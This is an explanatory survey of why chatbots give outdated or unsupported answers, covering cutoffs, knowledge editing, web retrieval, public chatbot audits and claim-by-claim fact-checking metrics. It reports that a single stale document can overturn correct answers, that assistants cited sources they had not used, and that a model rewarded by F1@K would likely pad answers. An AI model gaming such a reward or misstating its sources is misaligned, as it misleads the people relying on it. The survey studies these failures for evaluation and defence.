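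Telling a model to ignore knowledge from after a given date also works imperfectly. Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*, told Llama-3.3-70B to answer as if its knowledge ended before a historical event, then asked whether the event had happened. On average, the model correctly denied the event 72% of the time. This rose to 89.5% when the model first had to restate the cutoff and recall a relevant fact with its date.

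When asked "Who is the director of the Fenmark Trust as of October 2026?", a model cannot get Weil's name from data that end in January. At best, it can answer that Adeyemi was the director in January and that this may have changed.

### Why an outdated answer shows no doubt

If every document up to January names Adeyemi as director, a well-calibrated model might give a 95% chance that she holds the post, which would be right in January. If directors of such charities change at a rate of 20% a year, the chance that she is still in office nine months later, in October, is 0.95 × exp(−0.2 × 0.75), or about 82%. The model still gives 95%, because its parameters have not changed.

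Elbadry and colleagues' categories help separate this error from others. Suppose Helen Marsh ran the trust until 2021. A model with a January 2026 cutoff could get the October question wrong in three ways.

| Answer | Category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth Adeyemi | obsolete-current | she held the post at the cutoff |
| Helen Marsh | stale recall | she had left before the cutoff |
| Daniel Croft | confabulation | no record shows him in the post |

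A model without newer information cannot avoid the first error. In the second, the model names someone who had already left the post when training ended. If the post had not changed hands after the cutoff, naming Marsh would count as an *anachronism* and naming Adeyemi as *stable-correct*. An answer classed as a "confabulation" may occasionally name a real office-holder who is missing from the database.

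Elbadry and colleagues tested whether uncertainty reveals outdated knowledge in six models with up to 9 billion parameters. They measured uncertainty using word probabilities, agreement between repeated answers and existing detectors of false statements. These methods were given pairs of facts, one that had changed since the training cutoff and one that had not. They rated the changed fact as more uncertain only 49 to 56% of the time, which is close to chance. An uncertainty threshold at the 80th percentile missed 55% of the outdated answers.

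The researchers then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the models' internal activity as the models answered. The probe ranked the changed fact higher 80 to 93% of the time on facts that were not in its training data. A second probe could usually distinguish outdated answers a model had recalled from answers it had made up.

This is surprising, because a model cannot contain news from after its cutoff. The probe presumably detects signs that a change was likely, such as how long someone had held a post. How often the fact had changed before is only part of what it detects, since the probe scored about 90% on questions where the decay formula scored 71%.

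Elbadry and colleagues also compared pairs of models on positions whose holder had changed between the two models' cutoffs. The model with the earlier cutoff received the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. They take this as evidence that the signal depends on what each model has learned. The evidence is weaker because each model had its own probe, and the two probes' scores may not be on the same scale. The method also worked less well for facts that appeared with dates less often in a large sample of training text, so facts about a small charity would be a hard case.

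The probe could still help a developer decide which answers to check. When only 20% of answers could be checked, choosing them with the probe caught 63% of the outdated facts, compared with 49% for the decay formula and 45% for the model's uncertainty about its first word. But the probe requires access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial chatbot don't have. The formula requires only a record of past changes.

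It seems harder to find the cases where a model has a newer fact in memory but answers with an older one. Hossain and colleagues trained a detector for these conflicts, and it scored between 47 and 66%. They had more success changing the answers. When they copied the activity of a single upper layer from a question that included a date into the same question without one, the model switched to the newer name in 72 to 85% of conflicts. But this works only if somebody already knows which questions need it.

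### Editing and further training

*Knowledge editing* changes a stored fact without retraining the whole model. An editor specifies a subject, a relation and a new object, here "Fenmark Trust, director, Jonas Weil", and an algorithm adjusts the model to match. *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026) lists three standard tests. The model should give the new answer (reliability), still give it when the question is reworded (generality), and keep its answers to unrelated questions unchanged (locality).

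A model could pass all three tests and still name Weil as the director in 2024. *PRISM Edit* (2026) reports that the usual tests don't cover this, and introduces 22,708 dated records to check whether an edited model keeps the old answer for the old date and gives the new answer for the present. *RAG or Learning?* (2026) examines a fact that changes repeatedly, the identity of the world's richest person. After a series of edits with a method called WISE, a model gave mostly the same answer for different dates, because later edits had overwritten earlier ones.

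Editing can also damage a model that already has the new fact. In *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (2026), Qwen-2.5-7B correctly answered 60.8% of two-step questions about supposedly new facts before any editing, so its training data probably included many of them. Editing the facts in anyway caused internal conflicts at rates of up to 33.7%. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested earlier editing methods on a regularly updated set of real changes and found that they rarely did well on all the tests at once.

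Newer methods of editing a model's facts hold up over more edits. *EngramEdit* (2026) stores updates in a separate memory component, and the model could use the edited facts as steps in longer chains of reasoning. The method kept its advantage over others through 5,000 successive edits, but Vietnam's reform replaced 10,035 local units in a single day. Someone also has to notice each change before editing the model, which is easy for a national reform but hard for changes at thousands of small charities.

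Further training on recent text does not require such a list. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that a second stage of pretraining, on a smaller and more carefully chosen collection, moved the year implied by OLMo2's verb tenses forward by two years. But *LLMLagBench* notes that repeated training is often impractical for large models and risks *catastrophic forgetting*, in which learning new material damages what a model learned before. This is one reason developers seldom make major updates between releases.

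The form of the new text also matters. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) compared training on bare facts with training on stories that put those facts in context. The stories always worked better, and the updated models did no worse on a general knowledge test. A story about why Adeyemi left and what Weil did next gives a model more to connect with the new name than one sentence can.

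Even frequent training leaves a gap between a model's last update and the moment someone asks it a question. *EvoWiki* (2025) tests models on stable facts, changed facts and entirely new ones. It found that continued training worked best when combined with retrieval, which gives the model documents when it answers.

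## Does searching the web make answers accurate and current?

Many chatbots can search the web before they answer. Software runs a search and copies text from the results into the prompt before the model writes its answer. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. It doesn't change the model's parameters. It can supply Jonas Weil's name in October 2026 even though the training data end in January, but only if a page with his name exists, the search finds it and the model uses it correctly.

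### From the question to the cited answer

Suppose a charity regulator requires every charity with an annual income above £600,000 to have an audit. In June 2026 it announces that the threshold will rise to £800,000 on 1 September. In October, the treasurer of the Fenmark Trust, an invented charity with an income of £700,000, asks a chatbot whether the trust needs an audit. The right answer is no, but the model's memory contains only the old threshold.

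| Step | Possible error |
|---|---|
| Deciding whether to search | The model treats the threshold as settled knowledge and answers "£600,000, so yes" from memory. |
| Writing the query | The model adds "£600,000" or "2025" to the search terms, which brings up pages about the old rule. |
| Ranking the pages | A popular guide from 2024 comes out above the regulator's new notice. |
| Reading them | The notice mentions both figures, and the model picks up the old one. |
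| Resolving conflicts | The guide and the model's memory agree on £600,000, and the model sides with them against the notice. |
| Writing the answer | The model gives the new threshold correctly but still concludes that the trust needs an audit. |
| Citing | The answer gives £600,000 and links to the notice, which gives £800,000. |

If each of the seven steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, all seven would work only about 70% of the time. Real systems can do better because a later step may correct an earlier failure, for instance when a model finds only old pages and searches again.

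*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union and 22 public broadcasters, reports that in late May 2025 three assistants answered "Who is the Pope?" with Francis, who had died on 21 April. Gemini cited no page, so it may have answered from its training data. Copilot cited a Wikipedia article and gave the date of his death, but still called him the current pope. ChatGPT cited an unrelated Wikipedia article about the Finnish broadcaster Yle. An outsider can only guess which step failed in each case.

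Some reading errors are harder to notice. Asked about bird flu, Copilot wrote that a vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford", citing a BBC article from 2006. ChatGPT wrote that the police had reopened a murder case after a man's exoneration, but according to the cited article, they reopened it during his appeal. The BBC journalist who checked this answer called it unfair to the police.

### When an outdated page overturns a correct answer

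Search can also make a correct answer wrong. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, measured how often this happens. They collected 317 questions whose correct answers had changed, covering medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms, and traced both the old and new answers to dated official sources. They first asked each model the questions without documents. They then repeated the questions it had answered correctly, adding an outdated document to the prompt, and counted how many answers became wrong.

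In the mildest version, the document was one line with a year and the old recommendation, and the prompt contained no instructions for using it. The document overturned 37% of Qwen2.5-7B's correct medical answers and 30% of Llama-3.1-8B's. These figures rose to 75% and 66% when the prompt included an instruction to follow the document if it conflicted with the model's existing knowledge. Developers often write such instructions to stop a model from answering from memory.

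Larger models were not consistently safer. With the instruction, Llama-3.1-70B had both the highest rate among four open models, 91% in medicine, and the lowest, 17% in software. GPT-5.5, which answered nearly all the questions correctly on its own, dropped 74 of its 83 correct medical answers after receiving one outdated document.

The extra text alone does not explain this. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the outdated medical documents with current ones in the same format, no correct answer turned wrong, and the models corrected 97 to 100% of their earlier wrong answers. Search is useful because models follow the documents they are given, but for the same reason an old document can make a correct answer wrong.

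Ahmed and colleagues review earlier experiments in which researchers made a text contradict a model's memory by swapping names in a passage or writing coherent arguments for a false answer. Such texts could override a model's correct answer, although another study found that some models were not misled by deceptive context. An outdated document may mislead a model more easily than a forged one, because it is genuine and everything in it was once true.

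Telling the models when a question was asked did little to help. For 50 of the changes, Ahmed and colleagues showed the models the same old document and question twice, once with a question date before the change and once with a date after it. Qwen2.5-72B switched from the old answer to the new one in 6 of the 50 cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 7. When the prompt also stated when the old guidance had stopped applying, Qwen switched in all 50 and Llama in 47 or 50, depending on the format. The smaller models improved much less.

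Neither a model nor a reader who had not heard of a rule change could infer it from the dates 2019 and 2026 alone. Once the prompt includes the rule's end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Ahmed and colleagues found that the model components involved also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers. In practice, it is hard to get the end date into the prompt, since a guide from 2024 rarely contains the date on which it will become wrong.

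Asking models to judge whether documents are out of date is unreliable. In a separate test, the Llama model labelled every outdated medical document as superseded, but gave the same label to 39 of the 87 current ones. Models also sometimes followed a document they had labelled as superseded or uncertain.

Ahmed and colleagues had more success by reordering the search results. They gave the models sets of three documents, one current and two outdated, ranked by both relevance and recency. This ranking lowered the share of overturned answers by 4.6 to 10 percentage points. It had little effect when the documents lacked dates, and wrong dates could move an outdated document up the list.

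The experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect. A single line recommending the old treatment gives a model no reason to doubt it. A web search usually returns several full pages, some of which may mention the change. But several pages can also repeat the same outdated figure, which might make it look better supported.

### Why the newest page is not always the best

A simple ranking rule adds a bonus for recency to a page's relevance:

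score = relevance + 0.4 × 2^(−age in months / 12)

The bonus halves every 12 months. Suppose that in October 2026 the popular guide to charity audits is 24 months old and has a relevance of 0.9, while the regulator's notice is one month old and has a relevance of 0.7. The guide ranks first on relevance alone. With the bonus, the guide scores 1.00 and the notice scores 1.08, so the notice, which has the current figure, ranks first.

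The same rule can give the wrong answer in July, when the newest page is the regulator's June announcement. A model that misreads it would report £800,000 two months before the new threshold takes effect. A page's publication date only roughly indicates when its content applies.

Recency is a worse guide to breaking news, because the newest pages about a false rumour are often copies of it, and fact-checkers need time to investigate before they can publish a correction. In June 2025, a claim spread online that flight data showed Chinese cargo planes taking military aid to Iran. Six days after the claim appeared, NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news, asked 11 leading chatbots about it, and six repeated it as fact. Perplexity's automated account on X cited "multiple credible reports".

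Death tolls are different because early counts are usually too low and later ones correct them. The EBU study asked how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake of March 2025, about two months after it happened. Not counting sourcing problems, 47% of the answers had a significant fault, compared with 9% for a question about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The Finnish broadcaster Yle observed that assistants often combine articles from different dates into one account. Favouring the newest official count would help with a toll like this.

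So how much weight recency deserves depends on the question. For an official figure, a sensible rule is to prefer the newest page from the body that sets it. A rumour has no such body, so confirmation by independent sources is a better signal than a recent date.

People also publish false pages for search tools to find. According to Euronews (2025), a fabricated news report with AI-generated audio claimed that the leader of Moldova's parliament had compared Moldovans to a flock of sheep. When NewsGuard asked chatbots whether this was true, six repeated the claim as fact, and several linked to sites in a Russian network that imitates news outlets.

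Chatbots used to avoid some of these errors by declining to answer. The Decoder reports that in NewsGuard's tests they declined 31% of prompts in August 2024 and none a year later. NewsGuard attributes the change to live web search. In the later test, Inflection's chatbot spread false information in 56.67% of cases and Perplexity in 46.67%. NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor* explains that each test asks about ten false claims in three styles, so these percentages correspond to 17 and 14 answers out of 30. Because the tests use known falsehoods and some prompts are written to mislead, the percentages would greatly overstate the error rate on ordinary questions.

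The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported a similar problem with newer models in August 2026. Its journalists asked chatbots about fake images and false claims circulating online, including some about wars and the royal family. Several models gave them misinformation, both before and after the charity had written about the claims. Like NewsGuard's tests, this does not measure how often chatbots are wrong in general, because the journalists asked only about material they knew to be fake or false.

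### Whether cited pages exist and support the text

A model can write a web address token by token, as it writes any other text, so it can invent one. A system avoids this if its software inserts only links that the search returned. The broadcasters in the EBU study found links from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT that looked credible but did not work. Some pointed to the broadcasters' own sites, and the Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers would think it had deleted an article.

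A real link can also lead to the wrong page. In early 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools on 200 news articles from 20 publishers. The researchers made sure that an ordinary Google search would return each article in its top three results, according to TechSpot. They gave each tool an excerpt and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, according to Fortune (2025). Perplexity was wrong on 37% and Grok 3 on 94%. ChatGPT Search linked to the wrong article nearly 40% of the time and gave no link another 21% of the time, according to Futurism.

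The models in that test are now old, and few people use a chatbot to identify an excerpt. But the test is still good evidence about the ranking and citing steps, because each query had one correct page that an ordinary search engine could find.

In the EBU study, journalists checked whether the cited sources supported each answer. They found significant sourcing problems in 31% of answers. These included claims missing from the cited page, answers without any source, and false statements about where information came from. The rate was 72% for Gemini, 24% for ChatGPT, and 15% each for Copilot and Perplexity. Gemini gave no link to a specific page in 42% of its answers, and it often wrote phrases such as "according to CBC News" without citing anything from CBC.

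The prompts may have encouraged this, because they asked the assistants to use a particular broadcaster's sources where possible. The EBU suggests that Gemini said it had used them when it had not. But the other assistants received the same request, and no more than 4% of their answers had this fault.

Long lists of sources can be misleading too. When asked about the renaming of the Gulf of Mexico, Perplexity listed nine pages from the Belgian broadcaster VRT but referred to only three. The others included articles on first-class train seats and an outbreak of mumps. Yle's journalists called references that don't support the text "ceremonial citations". Votes on Search Arena suggest that such citations may still please readers.

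Good sources do not guarantee a correct answer either. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* evaluated answers about the news before the US midterm elections. Claude had the highest average score for source quality, yet 41% of its answers contained at least one factual error, compared with 43% for Grok, 25% for Gemini and 9% for ChatGPT. Such rates depend on how many claims each answer makes. If each answer makes ten independent claims, an error rate of 1% per claim means about 10% of answers contain an error, and a rate of 5% means about 40% do.

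Before relying on a citation, a reader therefore has to check that the page exists, that it contains the claim, and that the claim is right and current. The 2024 guide to charity audits would pass the first two checks.

### Audits of public chatbots

Of these audits, the EBU's gives the most detail on method. It tested the free versions of four assistants that can search the web, on their default settings, between 24 May and 10 June 2025. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on 2.5 Flash, while Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model. The 30 main questions came from audiences' real searches. The organisers favoured topics that most of the broadcasters had covered, and did not select for difficulty. Journalists rated 2,709 answers against the facts on the day of each answer, without knowing which assistant had written it.

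They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers. Significant accuracy problems appeared in 20% of answers, and the rate for each of the four assistants was between 18 and 22%. Gemini's sources were far worse than the others', but its facts were about as reliable, so the quality of an assistant's citations is a weak indicator of how often it is right.

The broadcasters have an interest in the result, since they want AI companies to credit them and regulators to act, but their published examples make most of the errors easy to verify. In the one comparison over time, the share of BBC-rated answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in December 2024 to 37% in mid-2025, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31% to 25%. These changes are approximate because the earlier round used paid versions of some assistants and different questions.

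Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026) addresses a weakness of tests that ask each question only once. The charity asked leading models the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. TRT Haber's October 2026 news report *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu* appears to describe this benchmark, and names the models as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok.

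Full Fact scored factuality and timeliness separately, so inventing a rule and citing an abolished one counted as different failures. It also scored transparency, consistency and civic responsibility. Its fact-checkers found that the models answered many questions reliably, but sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Several also made a similar mistake about place, presenting rules that apply in one part of the UK as if they applied in all of it.

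Asking the same 22 questions every day shows which answers change from one day to the next. Ten weeks of this produces about 1,500 answers per model, but on only 22 topics, so the results are stronger evidence about consistency than about accuracy in general.

None of the models repeated the central falsehoods behind the benchmark's more sensitive civic questions. This seems to conflict with the charity's August article, in which several models repeated false claims. A likely reason for the difference is that fact-checkers have spent years correcting old falsehoods about voting or asylum, so the training data and the web contain many corrections of those, but few or none of a rumour from this week.

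In finance, the most prominent 2026 figures come from *Artificial Authority*, a report by Saturn, a British company that supplies AI to financial advisers. Randall (2026) summarises it in *AI chatbots give wrong financial answers most of the time, study finds*. Saturn asked 18 free and paid models 121 questions about subjects such as pensions, mortgages and inheritance tax, asking each question five times. The 17 models still in use answered correctly 43% of the time on average. Claude Opus 5, a paid model, scored highest, at 61% with reasoning, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest among the free models, at 18%. Randall does not mention whether the models could search the web or how Saturn chose its questions.

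The headline's "wrong" is misleading. An answer passed only if it included every required figure, rule, warning and deadline, and more than half of the failures were due to incompleteness. Out-of-date rules caused 2.3% of failures (about 1.3% of all answers), and invented rules caused 6.1% (about 3.5% of all answers). In the medical test TempoMed-Bench, GPT-5 chose the outdated option 15% of the time, but every question there concerned a recommendation that had changed. Outdated answers may therefore be rare overall but common where the rules have recently changed. Saturn sells to advisers who compete with free chatbots, which is another reason to prefer its detailed counts to its headline.

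*How accurate are AI chatbots when we ask them a medical question?* (Houston, 2026) reports a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek in which a fifth of the answers were "highly problematic". That figure alone cannot show how much searching the web would help, because it does not separate outdated advice from invented or incomplete advice.

Results like these are specific to the product and settings tested. The consumer organisation Which? found differences between Google's AI Overviews and its Gemini chatbot on the same questions.

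### How much search adds to memory

None of these audits tested the same chatbot with and without search, so they cannot show what search contributed. Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a study that comes closer. Models rated the truth of claims from memory, with reasoning, with built-in web search, or with evidence that the researchers had selected. From memory, they scored roughly 0.1 to 0.3 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives each possible verdict equal weight. Web search was not enough to make them reliable, and the selected evidence helped much more. This suggests that these systems have more trouble finding the right page than reading it. Benchmarks such as FACTS, part of which tests models with a search tool, measure search performance more directly.

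Ahmed and colleagues' results allow a rough calculation. Suppose a model answers a type of question correctly from memory with probability *m*. A search returns one page, which is current with probability *c* and otherwise outdated. The model gives the right answer 98% of the time after reading a current page. An outdated page overturns a share *f* of its correct answers and corrects none of its wrong ones. Then

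accuracy with search = 0.98*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m* × (1 − *f*)

Search improves accuracy if this is greater than *m*. The table shows how often the page must be current for search to help, using the 30% and 66% that Ahmed and colleagues measured for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Correct from memory | Pages that must be current, *f* = 30% | Pages that must be current, *f* = 66% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | any | any |
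| 20% | 7% | 14% |
| 60% | 32% | 51% |
| 90% | 77% | 88% |

The calculation leaves out searches that return several pages and the risk of false pages, but it shows why the benefit of search varies so much. If a fact changed after the model's cutoff, as with Weil's appointment or the new audit threshold, the model's memory is always wrong and even a poor search can only help. If the search returns a current page 80% of the time and *f* is 30%, accuracy rises from 0 to 78%. For questions the model already answers correctly 90% of the time, the same search raises accuracy only to 91%. If the prompt also tells the model to trust whatever it finds, accuracy falls to about 85%.

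## How is a long text checked claim by claim?

Researchers split a long text into single claims and test each one against evidence. A ten-page history of the Fenmark Trust may contain hundreds of facts, and most can be right while a few names and dates are wrong. Calling the whole text true or false would be of little use to a reader. Judging it sentence by sentence is also too coarse, since *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

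### Why a wrong date hardly affects older measures

Older automatic measures compare a text with a human-written reference. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson, 2026) describes two of them, ROUGE and BLEU, which count the words and short phrases that both texts share. Suppose the reference is "Jonas Weil succeeded Ruth Adeyemi as director of the Fenmark Trust in March 2026". A false sentence that changes only the year to 2025 still contains 13 of the 14 words (93%), while the correct sentence "Weil took over from Adeyemi at the trust in March 2026" contains only 7 (50%).

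BERTScore, a later measure, compares numerical representations of words instead of the words themselves, so it can match "took over" with "succeeded". But 2025 and 2026 also have similar representations, because they occur in similar sentences, so a wrong year still lowers the score only slightly.

Fluency scores, such as the average probability a language model gives each word, have the same weakness. A model that lacks a fact, such as Weil's birthday, scores wrong dates about as highly as the right one, and it may score an outdated name above the current one.

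### Splitting, searching and labelling

Suppose a chatbot writes, "Ruth Adeyemi, a former solicitor, became director of the Fenmark Trust in 2021. She doubled its staff in three years and was an inspiring leader." A language model first splits this into claims: Adeyemi is a former solicitor, she became director in 2021, and she doubled the staff in three years. Most methods now drop the remark that she was an inspiring leader, which no source could prove or disprove.

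Each claim then has to make sense without the rest of the text. A web search for "She doubled its staff" would find nothing useful, so the claim becomes "Ruth Adeyemi doubled the staff of the Fenmark Trust in three years". The splitting instructions in *FactReasoner* (2025) also tell the model not to correct anything, because a correction would hide the error from the next step. Models extract claims well. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims that a model had extracted. Only one claim misrepresented the original text, and 13 needed context to be understood.

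The system then searches for evidence about each claim. A model compares the evidence with the claim and labels the claim supported, contradicted or, if the evidence is inconclusive, unverifiable. A formula turns the labels into a score for the whole text.

Min and colleagues established this approach in 2023 with FActScore. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and had freelancers check every claim against Wikipedia. The score was the share of claims that Wikipedia supported, averaged over the requests the system did not decline. InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and Perplexity, which searched the web, 71.5%. Claims near the end of a biography were less accurate than those near the beginning.

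Wei and colleagues introduced SAFE in 2024, along with a set of prompts called LongFact. SAFE checks claims using Google Search instead of Wikipedia, and adds steps to rewrite vague claims and discard irrelevant ones. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) criticised SAFE for splitting text into too many claims. From a passage about Longwood House, it produced four overlapping claims, including "Longwood House is a place". Their method, VeriScore, reads the neighbouring sentences while extracting claims and keeps only claims that can be checked against evidence. Raters preferred its lists of claims to SAFE's in 93% of comparisons. VeriScore is still in use, for example in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), with GPT-5 as the checker.

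### One text, several scores

Suppose a text makes 20 claims, of which 17 are supported, 2 are contradicted and 1 is unverifiable. Its precision is 17/20, or 85%, if the unverifiable claim counts against it, and 17/19, or 89%, if the formula excludes that claim.

This choice can matter far more than it does here. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using search results, and 176 were supported, 9 contradicted and 135 unsettled. Precision is 55% if the unsettled claims count as failures and 95% if they are left out. Song and colleagues count them as failures, so a low VeriScore may mean that the search found too little rather than that the text is false.

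Precision also favours short texts, because a model can avoid errors by writing little. SAFE's score, F1@K, counteracts this by treating *K* supported claims as a complete answer. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by *K*, up to a maximum of 1, and the score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. For a text with *n* claims and *S* supported ones, where *S* is no larger than *K*, it simplifies to

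F1@K = 2*S* / (*n* + *K*)

| Text | Claims | Supported | Precision | F1 at K = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example | 20 | 17 | 85% | 0.405 |
| The example without the unverifiable claim | 19 | 17 | 89% | 0.410 |
| Same length, no errors | 20 | 20 | 100% | 0.476 |
| Three times as long, same precision | 60 | 51 | 85% | 0.823 |

The long text scores far above the short one, even though it has nine unsupported claims and the short one has none. Until a text reaches *K* supported claims, adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is more than half the current score. In this example the threshold is about 20%, so even a detail with a 25% chance of being supported would help. A model trained with this formula as its reward is therefore likely to pad its answers.

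VeriScore sets *K* to the median number of claims in the answers of all the models under comparison. With *K* = 20, the example would score 0.85 instead of 0.405. Adding models whose answers contain more claims can therefore lower a text's score, even though the text hasn't changed.

### What counts as one claim

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares several methods on the same 380 answers, which averaged 465 words. SAFE checked 94 claims per answer and VeriScore checked 34, while the paper's own method checked about 18 sentences. One wrong date in a single claim therefore lowers an answer's precision by about 1 percentage point under SAFE and nearly 6 under ElementCheck.

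Very small claims can also lose their meaning. Song and colleagues give the example of a sentence saying that Andrew Johnson's impeachment "set a precedent" that impeachment should be reserved for serious misconduct. Each part may be easy to confirm, but the link between them is disputed. For the same reason, *TriQua* (2026) treats LongFact's abstract subjects, such as psychology and business, as harder to split than biographies. Wang and colleagues check simple sentences whole and examine the parts separately only when a sentence links many people, places or things, or contains unconnected facts.

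### True claims that mislead together

Checking claims one at a time does not check how they fit together. *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) tested this with 1,303 summaries of books and television episodes. A language model split each summary into events, the researchers shuffled them, and the model wrote a smooth story in the new order. In one example, Mike's violence comes before Amy leaves him and goes out with John. In the altered version, Amy's outing comes first and seems to provoke the violence, which shifts the blame even though each event did happen.

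They then measured how often a checker scored the true summary above the altered one. Guessing would be right 50% of the time, FActScore was right 50.5% of the time, and ROUGE about 54%. GPT-4o-mini reached 64% when it judged the whole text at once, and did worse as the checker inside FActScore. A method that also compared the order of events improved on the earlier claim-level methods by more than 8 points. They distorted the summaries deliberately, so the results don't show how often chatbots mislead in this way by accident.

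Omissions are harder still to catch, because a missing fact leaves no claim to check. Min and colleagues include a short biography of Mary I of England that is accurate but leaves out how she returned to the line of succession and became queen. Its F1@K score would be lower because it is short, but adding any other true details would make up the difference. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between AI models, notes that when caveats or counterevidence disappear, the remaining facts can mislead, even if much of the content survives. A history of the Fenmark Trust could correctly report that its income doubled under Adeyemi but omit that a single legacy accounted for the whole increase.

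### When the evidence or the checker is wrong

A "supported" label means only that the evidence agrees with the claim, so an outdated Wikipedia article can support an outdated claim. Min and colleagues examined 30 claims from Perplexity that their freelancers had labelled unsupported. In one case Wikipedia was wrong and inconsistent, and in three the freelancers had made a mistake.

Citations have the same limitation. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *DeepFact*, point out that a cited paper may be outdated, disputed or cherry-picked, so they check claims against the wider literature. *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for long research reports, requires one verdict on whether the cited source supports each claim and another on whether all the available evidence does. Under its instructions, failing to obtain a source does not count as a contradiction.

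The checker can also share the writer's mistakes. When Min and colleagues had ChatGPT judge its own claims without evidence, it gave them a score of 90%, while human checkers gave them 58%. It was just as lenient with InstructGPT's claims, scoring them 82% instead of 42.5%, so favouritism towards its own text doesn't explain the result. Models trained on similar data probably make similar mistakes. With Wikipedia passages to check against, ChatGPT scored its own claims at 65%.

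A checker can miss most unsupported claims even when it has search results to consult. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o-mini received ten search results for each sentence. It approved 94.5% of the supported sentences but caught only 16% of the unsupported ones. It missed even more when given twenty results or passages from the full pages. A second search aimed at the doubtful part of a sentence raised the catch rate to 52%, but the checker then rejected 11% of the supported sentences. About four-fifths of the sentences were supported, so a checker that approved nearly everything could still look accurate.

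### Agreement between checkers

People agree well on simple claims and much less on difficult ones. Min and colleagues' freelancers compared biographies with a single encyclopedia, while Song and colleagues' annotators had to interpret a list of search results. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic verdicts with human ones in two steps, first on whether an answer described the right person or thing, then on whether it gave three particular facts correctly.

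*Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) looked for errors in 1,749 examples from 14 tests that researchers use to evaluate fact-checkers. People re-examined the 344 examples on which AI checkers had made a good case against the official label.

| Who or what | Material | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Two freelancers (Min and colleagues) | Biographies and Wikipedia | 88–96% |
| Three annotators, all agreeing (Song and colleagues) | Claims and search results | 82% |
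| System and people (Robertson and colleagues) | Single facts | 88% |
| System and people (Robertson and colleagues) | Right person or thing | 79% |
| Two annotators (Seo and colleagues) | Disputed test examples | 52% |

Seo and colleagues found that 117 of their 1,749 examples had the wrong label and 159 were ambiguous, about 16% in total. One ambiguous case depended on whether the reader knows that "United" and "the Red Devils" both mean Manchester United. After they corrected or removed these examples, MiniCheck, a small model built for fact-checking, fell from second place to fifth. Differences of a few points between checkers may therefore reflect errors in the test.

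An automatic method can come close to the human total score while disagreeing about single claims, because missed errors and false alarms cancel out in an average. Min and colleagues' best automatic versions came within 2 points of the human scores. This gap doesn't measure how often the method mislabels a claim, though it is often quoted as the error rate. Labelling claims by coin toss gives a score of 50%, which is only about 8 points away from the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT. The automatic version that came closest for those two systems was almost 10 points too low for Perplexity.

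Research reports are harder to check than biographies. Huang and colleagues recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check AI-written reports on questions in their own fields. Among the claims, the researchers hid 143 with known answers, 120 of which contained a planted error. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They made roughly 56 mistakes, at least 33 of them on claims with a planted error, since only 23 of the hidden claims had none.

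The specialists then reviewed verdicts and evidence from AI checkers and could revise their labels. After three rounds with increasingly strong checkers, they were right about 90.9% of the hidden claims. They usually accepted good corrections and resisted bad ones. But the review never produced the right answer when a specialist and the AI checker had both been wrong about a claim, which happened with 11% of claims.

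### What checking costs

Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have one biography checked, or 10 to 15 cents per claim. Experts spent more than 400 hours on the 944 claims in Huang and colleagues' benchmark, or about 25 minutes per claim.

Automatic methods are cheaper, but the cheapest ones fail on research reports. In Huang and colleagues' test, SAFE was right about 55.9% of the claims and VeriScore about 52.5%. Around 59% of the claims were supported, so approving every claim would have been more accurate than either method. Both methods rely on short extracts from search results and tend to reject a claim when the extracts don't settle it. Huang and colleagues' own checker reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them. It reached 83.4% accuracy with the same underlying model. It cost $1.16 per claim, or about $230 for a report with 200 claims. Checking related claims in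 groups of ten cut the cost to 21 cents per claim but lowered accuracy to 76.3%.

### Why better writers are harder to check

Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones, which is much better than Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-4o-mini. The usefulness of its flags still depends on what share of the claims are false.

| False claims per 1,000 | Errors caught | False alarms | Flags that are real errors |
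|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 27% |
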